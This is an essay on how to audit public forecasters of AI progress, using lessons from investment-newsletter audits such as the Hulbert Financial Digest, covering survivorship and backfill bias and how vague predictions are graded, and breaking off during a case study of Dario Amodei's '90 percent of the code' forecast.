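# Scoring public forecasters of AI progress: lessons from audits of investment newsletters

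## Investment newsletter audits and public predictions about AI

An audit of a forecaster is an outsider's systematic record of what the forecaster predicted and how each prediction turned out. Outsiders have audited stock market advisers since the early 1930s. The best-known audit, the Hulbert Financial Digest, followed American investment newsletters from 1980 to 2016 and compared their advice with what the market did. People who predict the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) now have large audiences too. Much like newsletter subscribers did, these audiences hear many confident forecasters who contradict each other, and have no easy way to look up who has been right before.

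The newsletter audits are useful for learning how to score AI forecasters because the auditors had to decide what counts as a prediction and what counts as being right, despite protests from the people they were grading. But stock markets are unusual to forecast, and some of the auditors' findings may hold only for markets.

A "public forecaster" is any person or publication that makes predictions to a general audience, whether or not forecasting is their job. Examples include a newsletter editor and the chief executive of an AI company who tells an interviewer when machines will outdo people at most work.

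### What newsletters sold

An investment newsletter sells subscribers advice on what to buy and sell. In the late 1990s, most came out monthly, ran four to 20 pages an issue and cost roughly $35 to $300 a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If You Want His Advice* (1998), an interview with the Digest's founder, Mark Hulbert. *Performance Evaluation in Financial Economics* (Metrick, 2002) put the industry at more than 500 active letters with about 2 million subscribers. Anyone could start a letter without qualifications, and one well-known letter used astrology to predict the market. Federal regulators oversaw the letters of registered investment advisers and left most others alone, The Christian Science Monitor's *Straining a sea of ink for advice on investing* reported in 2001.

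People choosing an investment newsletter had little to go on except the advertising. To check an editor's claim about past gains, they would have needed years of back issues, the price of every recommended stock on the day each issue arrived, and a consistent way to interpret advice that was often vague. Hardly anyone would do that for one newsletter, let alone for every newsletter they were considering.

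Some newsletters also advertised their records misleadingly. Hulbert told the Los Angeles Times that the editor Stephen Leeb had advertised that his signals could have turned $10,000 into about $43 million over 12 years, a figure Leeb had calculated after the fact. The Securities and Exchange Commission later brought charges over how Leeb had attracted money to his mutual fund, and he paid a fine without admitting guilt. Another newsletter advertised a number-one rating from Hulbert. The text below the headline limited the claim to the 25 best-known newsletters, and several outside that group had done better.

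### How the Digest kept score

Hulbert got the idea of auditing newsletters in 1979 at an investment conference in New Orleans, where one editor after another said how much money his readers had made. Hulbert reasoned that they could not all be telling the truth, because they contradicted one another. To test a newsletter, he simulated the trades it recommended, timed to when an ordinary subscriber could have made them, and computed the return.

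Hulbert subscribed anonymously from different ZIP codes, at a cost of about $20,000 a year, so that no publisher could send him an early copy. He used prices from the day the issue arrived and a subscriber could act on it, so editors got no credit if a stock jumped before then. He also deducted what an investor would have paid to trade, excluding taxes. In 1998 that meant a 0.75% commission on each purchase and sale, plus the gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices.

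The harder part was working out what the advice was. Some letters printed a model portfolio, an explicit list of holdings for readers to copy, and Hulbert copied it. Where a letter ran several, he ranked it on a composite of them all, so that an editor could not get several shots at the top spot. For letters with no model portfolio he built one himself, under rules that Hulbert Ratings' *Methodology for Dealing with Ambiguous Advice* sets out. Unless the editor specifically advised otherwise, the portfolio:

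- kept all its money invested;
- used no borrowed money;
- put equal amounts into each security;
- held only the securities that the editor rated most highly at the time.

The last rule, under which Hulbert sold a stock when an editor downgraded it from "buy" to "hold", caused the most argument. Howard Ruff, editor of The Ruff Times, complained that if he recommended a stock at 64 and called it a hold from 70 until it reached 90, the Digest would sell it at 70. Hulbert answered that the money from the sale went into the stocks Ruff now rated higher. The rule could hurt Ruff only if his holds went on to beat his buys, and in that case Ruff had ranked them wrongly. Hulbert added that a new subscriber would buy only the stocks rated "buy". This seems mostly right for readers who copy such lists, but it ignores the commission on each switch, which a longtime subscriber who kept the stock would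 not have paid.

Hulbert was trying to measure the results of a "me-too" reader, one who copies whatever the current list says. Other readers could follow all of an editor's advice and still end up with a different portfolio. Just before the crash of 1987, one editor advised keeping 5% of the portfolio in put options, which gain value when prices fall. By mid-November the options had grown to nearly 50% of the portfolio, and in the new issue the editor told readers to "continue" to have 5% in them. It was unclear whether readers should sell most of the options or keep what had started out as 5%. Hulbert conceded that there was no single right way to settle such cases. He fixed a rule in advance, applied it to everyone, and invited editors who disliked it to write more clearly.

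Hulbert told the Los Angeles Times that many newsletters had created model portfolios at least partly because he was tracking them. Many others remained too vague to grade. In 1985, fewer than half of 45 newsletters he reviewed earned his top mark for clarity, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The fellow who tracks how newsletters perform*. In 1998 he was tracking 160 of about 500. His results therefore describe only the editors whose advice was clear enough to grade.

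Scoring only model portfolios also left out some recommendations. In late 2000 Bob Brinker, the editor of the newsletter Marketimer, recommended a trade in the Nasdaq 100 index that lost money. Kiplinger's *Four Top Performing Newsletters* recounts that Hulbert did not count the trade because Brinker had recommended it outside his model portfolios, and that angry readers wrote to complain. Their complaint was reasonable, and anyone who audits people who talk in many places has to decide which places count.

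### What the record showed

Hulbert compared each portfolio with an index of the whole stock market. The index was his baseline, the simple forecast that a forecaster must beat to have added anything. An investor who knows nothing can buy the whole market and hold it, so an editor who made 10% in a year when the market made 15% had cost his readers money.

Fewer than 10% of the advisers for whom the Digest had complete data beat the market between mid-1980 and January 31, 2016, around the time the Digest's owner closed it. Kiplinger's *Investment Newsletters Lose Their Referee* took the figure from Hulbert's final issue. Editors did a little better over shorter periods. In 1998 Hulbert estimated that about 80% of letters would trail an index over time, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that five of 27 had beaten one over the ten years to January 2001. If most editors had no edge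 and paid to trade, the share of winners would be expected to fall over time, because luck tends to even out while costs add up. At 1998 commission rates, an editor who replaced the whole portfolio once a year started about 1.5 percentage points behind an index with no trading costs. Some of the shortfall therefore came from trading costs and is little evidence of how good the forecasts were.

Returns could also overstate an editor's skill. The Prudent Speculator ranked first over 15 years, and for much of that time it invested nearly two dollars for every dollar its followers had put in. Hulbert said its portfolio lost about 60% in one day in the 1987 crash. He published a second ranking that adjusted for risk, and few of the top earners did as well on it.

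Academic economists later worked through the Digest's archive, as the research site CXO Advisory notes, and came away about as unimpressed as Hulbert.

The tradition is older than the Digest and starts with *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (Cowles, 1933). Cowles was a businessman who had closed his own market letter in 1931 after telling subscribers that he did not know enough to predict the market. He examined 45 professional agencies, some of which picked individual stocks while others forecast the market as a whole. Among the market forecasters, 24 publications fell short of the average random performance by 4% a year between January 1928 and June 1932, according to a passage quoted by the investment blog The Irrelevant Investor. Cowles also compared the real forecasters with 24 imaginary ones who acted at random. The best real forecasters did no better than the luckiest imaginary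 ones, and the worst tended to do worse than the unluckiest.

Cowles's follow-up paper, *Stock Market Forecasting* (1944), shows how he turned prose forecasts into numbers. Two readers independently graded how bullish each forecast was, meaning how strongly it predicted that prices would rise, and Cowles averaged their grades. He then assumed that an investor following the forecasts would put all their money into stocks after a fully bullish one, half after a doubtful one, and none after a fully bearish one. If the market rose 10%, a dollar invested on a fully bullish forecast became $1.10, while a dollar in the baseline portfolio, which always kept half its money in stocks, became $1.05.

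Neither man relied on a hit rate, the share of graded predictions that proved right. This makes sense for investors, because an adviser can be right about nine small gains and lose everything on the tenth call. Predictions about AI are rarely tied to a portfolio, so a hit rate is often the first thing an auditor can compute. It needs careful handling because a forecaster can raise it at will by predicting what everyone already expects.

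### Who predicts AI progress, and how

The most widely heard predictions come from the heads of AI laboratories, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They see systems before the public does, but they also have products to sell and money to raise. Academic and industry researchers make predictions in talks, papers and interviews. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also make predictions, often that a method will stall or a promised product will disappoint. An audit that left them out would cover only one side.

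Other forecasters make predictions more formally. Users of the website Metaculus assign probabilities to questions about what will happen by a set date. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field led by the investor Nathan Benaich, includes predictions for the coming year, and its authors grade the previous year's predictions. This is more than most forecasters do, but it falls short of an audit because they are grading their own work.

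Public predictions about AI vary widely in how easy they are to grade. A forecast of a company's revenue is about the easiest, at least when the company publishes accounts. A forecast of a score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems, is nearly as easy to grade if the forecaster names the test and the date. Forecasts of when AI will reach some broad level of ability attract the most attention and are much harder to grade, because people disagree about what the level is. Predictions of social effects, such as effects on jobs, raise a further problem, because even if employment in some occupation falls, someone still has to show that AI was the reason. Scenarios, which are long narratives of how the next few years might go, can contain dozens of separate claims, and the author may have offered the whole thing as an illustration rather than a forecast.

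Most public predictions about AI lack a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for judging whether the prediction was right or wrong. For example, "AI will transform radiology by 2030" has none. "By December 31, 2030, US hospitals will read most screening mammograms without a radiologist" comes close to having one, although an auditor would still want to name the source of the figures.

Forecasters who state probabilities can also be tested for calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If someone is well calibrated, the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Testing this takes many predictions, and in this respect AI forecasting seems quite different from the newsletter business.

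### Where forecasting AI differs from forecasting markets

Stocks have an undisputed closing price every trading day, and newsletter editors make many recommendations. *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations* (Graham and Harvey, 1994) covers 15,172 recommendations from 237 newsletters over about 12 years, or about 64 per newsletter. Even a long record gives only an imprecise estimate of performance. Metrick calculated that for a typical portfolio of 100 stocks followed for ten years, the 95% confidence interval for the manager's performance is about 12 percentage points a year wide.

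Someone who predicts human-level AI by 2035 gives an auditor only one outcome to score. The auditor may have to wait years for it, and people may well disagree then about whether human-level AI has arrived. Smaller predictions come due sooner, but people also argue about whether the model used outside tools, whether the test questions had leaked into its training data, and whether a company's own figure counts. An auditor can settle such points beforehand, much as Hulbert did with "hold", but can't do much about the shortage of outcomes.

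The other big difference is what the forecaster has to beat. If everyone expects a drug company to have an excellent year, investors have already bid up its shares, so an adviser who recommends them may be entirely right about the company and still earn his readers only an ordinary return. The price already reflects public forecasts, including his own once he has published it. To beat the market, he has to be right where other investors are wrong, and by enough to cover trading costs.

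Most baselines for AI don't incorporate public information the way market prices do. A trend line through past benchmark scores reflects only those scores, so a forecaster who has read in the news that a much larger model is about to come out can beat it. The Digest's figure of under 10% is therefore not a good estimate of how many AI forecasters would beat a simple baseline. The true share could be far higher, or it could be low for reasons unrelated to efficient prices, such as forecasters saying what their audience likes to hear.

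How an AI forecaster scores depends heavily on the baseline. Instead of a trend line, an auditor could use the odds on a prediction market, where people bet on dated questions. Those odds, like a share price, already reflect much of what public forecasters have said. Most individuals would probably do worse than the market, but that would not show that they knew nothing about AI.

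## Choosing whom to track and keeping those who stop

An auditor can grade every prediction correctly and still misjudge how accurate forecasters are as a group by tracking the wrong people. The natural approach of starting with forecasters who are active today and reviewing their past predictions leaves out everyone who gave up, and people probably give up more often after being wrong.

Suppose 1,000 forecasters have no skill. Each makes one call a year with a 50% chance of being right, and those who are wrong in the first year quit. About 500 remain. In the second year half of them are right again, so 250 have a perfect record and 250 have one hit and one miss. The 500 average 75%, and an auditor who saw only them would think they were skilled. But all the forecasters together made 1,500 calls over the two years and got 750 right, which is 50%. Those who remain will also get about half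 of their next calls right. This error of judging a group only by the members who remain is called survivorship bias. The bias grows with time. If those who are wrong in the second year also quit, the 250 who are left will average 83% after the third year.

Including the people who quit fixes this only if the auditor also averages correctly. Averaging each person's hit rate gives 37.5%, since 500 forecasters have a record of 0%, 250 have 50% and 250 have 100%. That is too low, because the people who started with a miss stopped before they could make up for it. Averaging over all calls gives the correct 50%, but the forecasters who make the most calls dominate that figure, so it makes sense to publish both averages and say how many people stopped.

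### Newsletters that closed

Jaffe and Mahoney (1998) studied the stock picks in the Digest's archive and found that newsletters with poor past performance were more likely to go out of business. An audit of only the newsletters still in print would therefore have tended to overstate the industry's performance.

Graham and Harvey avoided survivorship bias because their data supplier added each letter on the day it first arrived and deleted nothing when a letter closed. They noted that several studies of mutual funds had included only funds that survived for decades. If they had kept only the letters that lasted their whole sample, from June 1980 to December 1992, they would have had 13 of the 237.

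Only 17 of the 237 portfolios were there at the start, and 13 of those lasted to the end. The other 224 were not all failures, since most of the 237 joined after 1980. Graham and Harvey also counted each portfolio separately, so one publication can appear several times.

The bias also seems to have been much smaller than in the example with 1,000 forecasters. An equal mix of all the letters returned 10.9% a year after trading costs, and an equal mix of those with more than four years of advice returned 10.7%. This test is rough because the four-year rule also excludes good letters that started late. Some awful letters did last, though. The Granville Market Letter's traders' portfolio, one of the 13, lost 5.4% a year. How much survivorship bias matters depends on how closely quitting follows failure, and an auditor can only find that out by keeping the people who quit in the sample.

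### Records that begin after a success

Backfill bias arises when someone adds a past record to a collection only after it has come to look good. For example, an editor could privately run eight portfolios for three years, each making one coin-flip call a year. On average, one of the eight would be right all three times. The editor could then launch that one as a newsletter with a perfect three-year history, and every number in it would be true. Metrick (1998), in *Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data*, used records of 153 newsletters, and those records were free of both survivorship and backfill bias. Graham and Harvey's data were protected from backfill because a newsletter's record began when it arrived in the mail, so editors could not add earlier results.

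An editor could get a similar effect openly by running several portfolios and advertising the best one. Graham and Harvey's data include seven entries for one newsletter, Bob Nurock's Advisory.

| Portfolio | Period | Return per year after trading costs |
|---|---|---|
| TMI, no shorting | June 1980 to August 1990 | 22.5% |
| TMI, with shorting | June 1980 to August 1990 | 19.9% |
| Model | December 1983 to December 1992 | 10.9% |
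| Index fund | January 1989 to December 1992 | 8.9% |
| Sector funds | December 1988 to May 1992 | 6.2% |
| ELVES short-term, no shorting | December 1988 to October 1992 | 4.8% |
| ELVES short-term, with shorting | December 1988 to October 1992 | −11.8% |

Only the two TMI portfolios beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the same months. The periods differ, so the seven can't be fairly compared with one another. But a publisher with results like these could truthfully advertise a return of 22.5% a year. Hulbert's composite ranking addressed this problem well.

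Commentators may also become known through a lucky start. In *Guru Grades* (2026), CXO Advisory, which grades stock market commentators on their public forecasts, suspected that the media start quoting people after a dramatic hit and drop them after a run of misses. The cumulative share of forecasts that proved right fell from 50.0% at the end of 2002 to 45.5% at the end of 2006. The graders suggested that early luck might have brought people attention, or the confidence to publish, and then run out. They also suggested that their own grading might have become stricter. The share was back up to 47.7% two years later, so the lucky-start explanation remains unconfirmed.

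But the reasoning behind it is sound, as the example of the 1,000 forecasters shows. Suppose the 500 who were right in the first year become famous for it, and an auditor then enrols them. After two years, they average 75% if the auditor counts the calls that made them famous, but 50% if the count starts at enrolment. So a forecaster's score should include only predictions made after the auditor enrolled them.

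CXO Advisory originally looked for commentators with about 20 forecasts spread over at least two years. That is reasonable for grading individuals, but it excludes anyone who quit early. Its current scoreboard is better in this respect, since it covers 42 people and, as of December 2, 2026, had graded 21 and listed the rest as not yet graded.

### How AI predictions go missing

Nobody has tracked AI forecasters the way the Hulbert Financial Digest tracked investment newsletters. People predict AI progress in posts, podcasts and interviews, so a forecaster who turns out wrong doesn't have a newsletter to close and can just delete the post or stop giving dates. Arguments about who was right then depend on what people remember.

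For example, a participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, wanted to compare how well the timelines of Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, had aged. In 2020, Cotra had given a median date of 2050 for "transformative AI". The participant knew of no official timeline from Yudkowsky, so they used a bet he made in 2017, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and a tweet from December 2022. Even Cotra's date required a guess about how it would translate to a more extreme level of AI, and the participant asked people who had known her views at the time to correct that guess.

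Forecasters can lose track of their own predictions too. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, Eli Lifland traced his own forecasts and those of Daniel Kokotajlo, his collaborator on the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had followed the field since about 2013, but the two could find no numerical prediction of his from before 2018. That year, his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, was 2070. His record is therefore missing about five years, even though both forecasters were willing to publish their changes of mind.

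It helps if someone records predictions as they come out. Jessica Taylor publishes a list of AI predictions every year and grades the old ones. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she graded 12 predictions about 2025 and judged one correct, one partly correct and ten false or mostly false. In nine of those ten, the forecaster had expected too much of AI. The correct one was Gary Marcus's prediction that AI would fall short on a set of tasks.

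Taylor's list is limited evidence that people who predict AI progress are usually too optimistic. She calls it a convenience sample and points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. Someone who expected an uneventful 2025 probably said nothing that anyone thought worth recording.

Collections that select predictions by their outcome are much worse. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists one failed prediction from each of 23 people, 22 of whom gave too early a date. The compilers describe it as a curated sample, but the way they chose the predictions nearly guaranteed that result. A prediction that AI will do something by 2020 misses its deadline only if the date was too early. Someone who predicted 2060 for something that happened in 2020 was also wrong, but missed no deadline and so would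 not be on the list.

A list of famous failed forecasts can't establish that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped, though it may have been. This matters because people draw practical conclusions from such lists. Muehlhauser (2016) reported encountering the view that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped, and that view can tempt people to discount today's forecasts.

### Testing a historical collection

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI. They concluded that forecasters most often put it 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like 15 older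 predictions that had already failed.

The finding about experts came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how a forecaster arrived at a prediction. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and MIRI added a warning to the paper in October 2017.

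AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how Grace's research group had meanwhile edited the collection. The group removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, survey results entered as if they were one person's view, and some entries it thought had been collected in a biased way. It also added a few missing predictions, bringing the total from 95 to 65. The median date stayed at 2030 and the mean went from 2040 to 2046. When AI Impacts sorted people by field, however, clear differences appeared. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for researchers working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers, under a slightly different way of reading the dates. The groups were small, with 13 and 16 people.

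The collection contains only statements people chose to make in public, and cleaning the data cannot change that. AI Impacts compared it with seven surveys of roughly similar people. About half of the surveys produced later dates than the public statements, and the others produced roughly the same dates. AI Impacts put the typical gap at around a decade, but the groups were only loosely matched, so I would not rely on the exact figure.

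The contrast is more striking for the early years. All six of the collection's predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away. But Donald Michie's early survey of 63 researchers had a median of 50 years, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. The survey seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so the median is coarse. Even so, the answers of 63 surveyed researchers are better evidence of what the field believed than six volunteered predictions.

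AI Impacts also found a flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted human-level AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. If it still doesn't exist at the end of 2010, all three batches of ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year batches and one of the 30-year batches have. Ten-year predictions then make up half of the failures, although they were only a third of all predictions. Failed predictions should therefore tend to have shorter time horizons than predictions in general, even if forecasters never change their habits.

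In its first few years, any new audit of AI forecasters will mostly grade short-term predictions, because those come due first. If progress is slow, the people who expected fast progress will have nearly all the misses, while those who said "not before 2045" will have no predictions that can be graded yet.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) later took a different approach in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, closely examining five cases, including the original Dartmouth conference on AI and Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of the field. This is a good way to learn how a forecast goes wrong, but it can't supply a hit rate, since predictions often become famous because of how they turned out.

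### Rules for entry and retention

An auditor should choose forecasters on a fixed date, using a criterion other than their record, such as audience size or role. On January 1, for example, an auditor could enrol the chief executives of the ten largest AI companies and the 100 most-followed people who write mainly about AI. A commenter on Taylor's list proposed something similar, collecting the predictions of the top 100 or so AI influencers. Anyone could draw up such a list without knowing who had been right, and it would include critics as well as enthusiasts. Newcomers would join on the same date the following year.

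The choice of role still affects the result. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests that AI experts probably underestimate the time to human-level AI, perhaps by decades, because optimists are overrepresented among them. An auditor who tracks only laboratory heads shouldn't present the results as a measure of informed opinion. Choosing people by audience size can favour those whose early predictions were lucky, so scores should begin at enrolment. Older predictions are worth keeping as background in a separate, unscored list.

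The auditor then has to search sources named in advance, on a schedule, and archive every prediction in them, good or bad. Otherwise people will go looking for a prediction because it has just come true. The auditor should save copies because links can stop working, as some of CXO Advisory's links to old forecasts have. If a forecaster deletes a post, the auditor keeps the copy and notes the deletion. If a forecaster changes their mind, the auditor adds the new prediction with its date and leaves the old one unchanged.

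Everyone who joins the list stays on it permanently. Graham and Harvey carried a newsletter's last recommendation forward each month until the editor changed it or explicitly withdrew it, and AI forecasters who go quiet need similar treatment. Someone who said in 2026 that AI would run a company by 2029, and has not mentioned it since, still has a prediction due in 2029. A chief executive who loses the job stays on the list, and the successor joins at the next enrolment date. Even if readers don't care about people who have stopped forecasting, keeping them takes little work, since they produce nothing new to collect, and without them the group average drifts towards the 75% of the worked example.

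Finally, the auditor should publish the number of predictions found next to the number graded. The State of AI Report (2026) does this for its own forecasts. It has made 78 since 2018, of which 69 have grades and nine are still open. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), a small website that tracks 56 predictions by three forecasters, computes its hit rate only from the predictions it has resolved. This is normal, but readers also need to know how many predictions were found. An 80% hit rate on ten graded predictions covers most of a forecaster's predictions if the auditor found 12 in all, but if the auditor found 200, the hit rate on the other 190 is unknown.

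## Turning vague statements into claims that can be graded

Many of the statements an auditor has archived can't be scored as written. For example, a commentator writes that stocks look vulnerable, or that AI will soon do most office work. Someone has to decide what such a statement predicted before anyone can check whether it came true, and the forecaster's score can depend as much on that decision as on what happened.

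### Grading 6,582 stock market forecasts

CXO Advisory made such decisions for 6,582 forecasts of the US stock market by 68 commentators. It collected the forecasts between 2005 and 2012, partly from archives, so the oldest dates from the end of 1998. All were free to read on the web, which let anyone look up the wording and dispute a grade.

The graders excluded forecasts that were too vague, as well as forecasts whose conditions required data other than stock returns, which would rule out "stocks will rally if inflation falls." If a commentator hadn't given a time horizon, the graders usually based it on how often that person published, so a weekly columnist's "I'm bullish" became a forecast about the next week and a monthly writer's became a forecast about the next month.

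"Bullish" needed a definition too, because stocks usually rise and a permanent optimist would otherwise look skilled. The graders counted a bullish forecast as right only if the market rose by more than its usual amount, which they put at about 0.1% over a week, 0.6% over a month, 2% over three months, 4% over six months and 8% over a year. A bullish six-month forecast was therefore graded wrong if the S&P 500 gained only 1%.

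Some forecasts turned out partly right and partly wrong. The graders entered each of these as one hit and one miss, so it counted twice, whereas half credit would have counted it once. Mike Paulenoff, for example, has 12 forecasts and a score of 35.7%. No number of hits out of 12 gives that score, but five out of 14 does, so two of his forecasts were apparently entered both ways. With half credit he would have had four out of 12, or 33.3%. The difference is small, but double entry always pulls a score towards 50%.

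Of the forecasts, 46.9% were right. Averaging each forecaster's accuracy gives 47.4%, with individuals ranging from 20.8% to 68.2%. CXO Advisory has also graded predictions made since 2022.

CXO Advisory acknowledges several weaknesses in its method. It weighted every forecast equally, although some matter more to investors than others. It measured returns from the close on the day of publication, even if the forecast had come out that morning, though this rarely changed a grade. For a few people with small samples, it included forecasts that weren't explicitly about future stock returns. Consecutive forecasts also overlapped. Someone who repeats a six-month outlook every week publishes it about 26 times before the first forecast comes due, and those 26 grades provide much less evidence of skill than grades on 26 separate predictions would.

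The most serious weakness on CXO Advisory's list is probably that grading vague forecasts takes judgment. A grader's prejudices don't tend to cancel out the way random errors do, and CXO Advisory lists hostility towards the commentators as a possible reason why average accuracy fell below 50%. Its description of the method doesn't mention hiding the market's later moves from the grader. If a commentator wrote in August 2008 that stocks faced "a challenging few months", a grader who knows about the crash that followed will probably read this as bearish and mark it right. Without that knowledge, the same grader might have thrown it out as too vague.

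Most of these rules would work for AI predictions, but the one about horizons would not, because people who post about AI every day may be making predictions about 2035. If an AI forecaster gives no deadline and the context doesn't supply one, the auditor should record that there is none.

### Giving some forecasts more weight

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, tried to fix the equal weighting. They kept CXO Advisory's verdicts on which forecasts were right and changed only how much each one counted. A forecast got a weight for its horizon:

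- 0.25 for up to one month, or for no stated horizon;
- 0.50 for up to three months;
- 0.75 for up to nine months;
- 1.00 for anything longer.

They multiplied this by 1.0 if the forecast was specific enough for an investor to act on and by 0.5 if it wasn't. "The market will experience a correction" counted as specific, but a warning of volatility in the next few days did not. A forecaster's accuracy was the total weight of their correct forecasts divided by the total weight of all their forecasts. Someone who got one specific year-ahead call right and three vague calls about the coming week wrong would score 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.125), or 73%. Weighting all four calls equally would give 25%.

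The new weights lowered most forecasters' scores and raised those of only 37%. In *Guru Re-grades*, CXO Advisory's own summary of the exercise, Steve LeCompte reports that the average forecaster moved 4.6 places in the ranking. James Oberweis fell from fifth to 18th, Peter Eliades rose from 63rd to 34th, and Robert Prechter stayed last.

It isn't clear that the new ranking is better. John Buckingham went from 11th to first as his accuracy rose from 59% to 79%, based on 17 forecasts. When a few forecasts carry most of the weight, luck on those few has more effect on the score. Bailey and colleagues gave 66% of all forecasts the lowest horizon weight and 14% the highest. Under the standard formula for weighted samples, 100 forecasts with that mix provide about as much evidence as 70 equally weighted ones. This may partly explain why the new scores were more spread out, with some forecasters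 below 20% and others above 70%.

The case for the horizon weights is also weak. Bailey and colleagues argue that long-range forecasts deserve more weight because trends outlast short-term noise, which would make these forecasts better evidence of skill. Later they write that the long term is harder to forecast than the short term. Either could be a reason to reward a correct long-range call, but the two are in tension, and neither justifies counting a year-ahead call exactly four times as much as a week-ahead one.

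A computer program assigned the weights by looking for keywords, such as "soon", which marked a forecast as very short-term. Bailey and colleagues coded 14 forecasters by hand, adjusted the keywords until the program gave similar results, and reported an average error of 7.84% on those same 14. They didn't report checking the program against hand coding for the other 54. They also compared each forecaster's overall accuracy rather than the individual codings, so mistakes in opposite directions could cancel out. Their total was 6,627 forecasts, compared with CXO Advisory's 6,582, and LeCompte traced the discrepancy to four forecasters.

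For AI predictions, it would be simpler to keep the weights equal and report short-range and long-range results separately, so readers who care more about long-range predictions can look at those results. "Soon" is a much less useful keyword for AI, where it can mean next month or some time before 2040.

### Inferring a forecast from what someone does with money

An auditor can sometimes skip the words altogether. The newsletters that Graham and Harvey studied recommended how to divide money between stocks and cash, and most investors would hold more stocks if they expected the market to do well. The difficulty is that a letter might also recommend few stocks because its readers are cautious. Graham and Harvey separated the two with a standard model of how investors trade off risk and return. In simplified form:

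forecast market return above cash = risk aversion × expected variance of the market × share in stocks

They estimated each letter's risk aversion from its recommendations over at least four years and assumed that it stayed constant. They took the expected variance, a measure of how much the market swings, from a statistical model and used the same figure for every letter. Suppose the variance is 0.0256, which corresponds to yearly swings of about 16%. A letter with a risk aversion of 7 that recommends 80% in stocks implies a forecast return of 7 × 0.0256 × 0.8, or about 14% above cash. A letter with a risk aversion of 14 that recommends 40% implies the same forecast.

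The inferred forecasts had almost no value. The average forecast explained none of the variation in the market's monthly returns, excluding the month of the 1987 crash, while a simple statistical model explained 3%. The average forecast got the market's direction right 62.7% of the time, but it predicted a rise every month, so this mostly shows that the market usually rose.

The method relies on assumptions about editors' motives instead of judgments about their wording. If an editor sold stocks because he expected a more turbulent market than the statistical model predicted, Graham and Harvey's formula would treat him as expecting lower returns. Some judgments about wording remained, because the company that supplied the data sometimes "clarified" vague recommendations before Graham and Harvey received them.

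With AI, the nearest equivalent is to infer beliefs from bets and investments. Bets are easier to interpret than investments. Someone who risks $100 to win $300 on an event presumably thinks it has at least a 25% chance, since 100 / (100 + 300) = 0.25. But people also bet for publicity or to support a cause, which costs little when the stakes are small. And someone who bets on human extinction can't collect afterwards, so the other side has to pay in advance, and the bet then partly reflects how much someone wants money now.

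Investments are harder to turn into gradable claims. Buying shares in a chip maker could mean that someone expects human-level AI by 2030, or just that they expect companies to keep buying chips. In the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't buy more computing power if AGI was imminent. The question is worth asking a forecaster, but the answer doesn't settle what he believes. A company that buys too much and is wrong about the timing by a year or two could go bankrupt, so it might hold back even if its leaders thought early AGI was likely. Auditors should probably treat bets and investments as background, and score a bet only when its terms amount to a dated prediction.

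### "90 percent of the code"

Amodei made one of the best-known recent predictions about AI on March 10, 2025, while answering a question about jobs. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said, meaning a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where AI wrote "essentially all of the code".

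This is much more precise than most public predictions, with a number and a deadline. An auditor would still have to settle several things:

- "The code" could be all the code in the world, the code that professional developers write, or the code at Anthropic. He introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", which hints at Anthropic but doesn't limit it to Anthropic.
- The 90% could refer to lines that developers merge, meaning that they add them to a shared codebase, or to everything AI produces, including scripts that someone runs once and deletes. It could also refer to the work of programming.
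- The latest date for the first claim is September 10, 2025. The twelve months in the second could run from the day he spoke or from the day AI reached 90%.

Amodei did not predict that 90% of programmers would lose their jobs within six months, though his forecast is popularly read that way. Immediately after making it, he said that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and make the overall design decisions.

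Nobody has measured AI's share of all code. Surveys rely on developers' estimates and define AI's contribution differently. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports a survey of 1,149 people in which the company Sonar counted code that AI had generated or "significantly assisted". *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) covers a survey about AI-generated code by the software company JetBrains, so the two surveys' results don't show a trend.

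The most careful source on Anthropic in 2025 is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 post by a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its figures are estimates, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. Anthropic published an official figure in 2026 in *When AI builds itself*. Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026) contains claims about individual engineers.

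| Whose code, and what counts | Had AI reached 90% by September 10, 2025? | Later figure | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in general, code they contribute | No: about 42% in 2025 | 47% in 2026 | EconoTimes; Cross |
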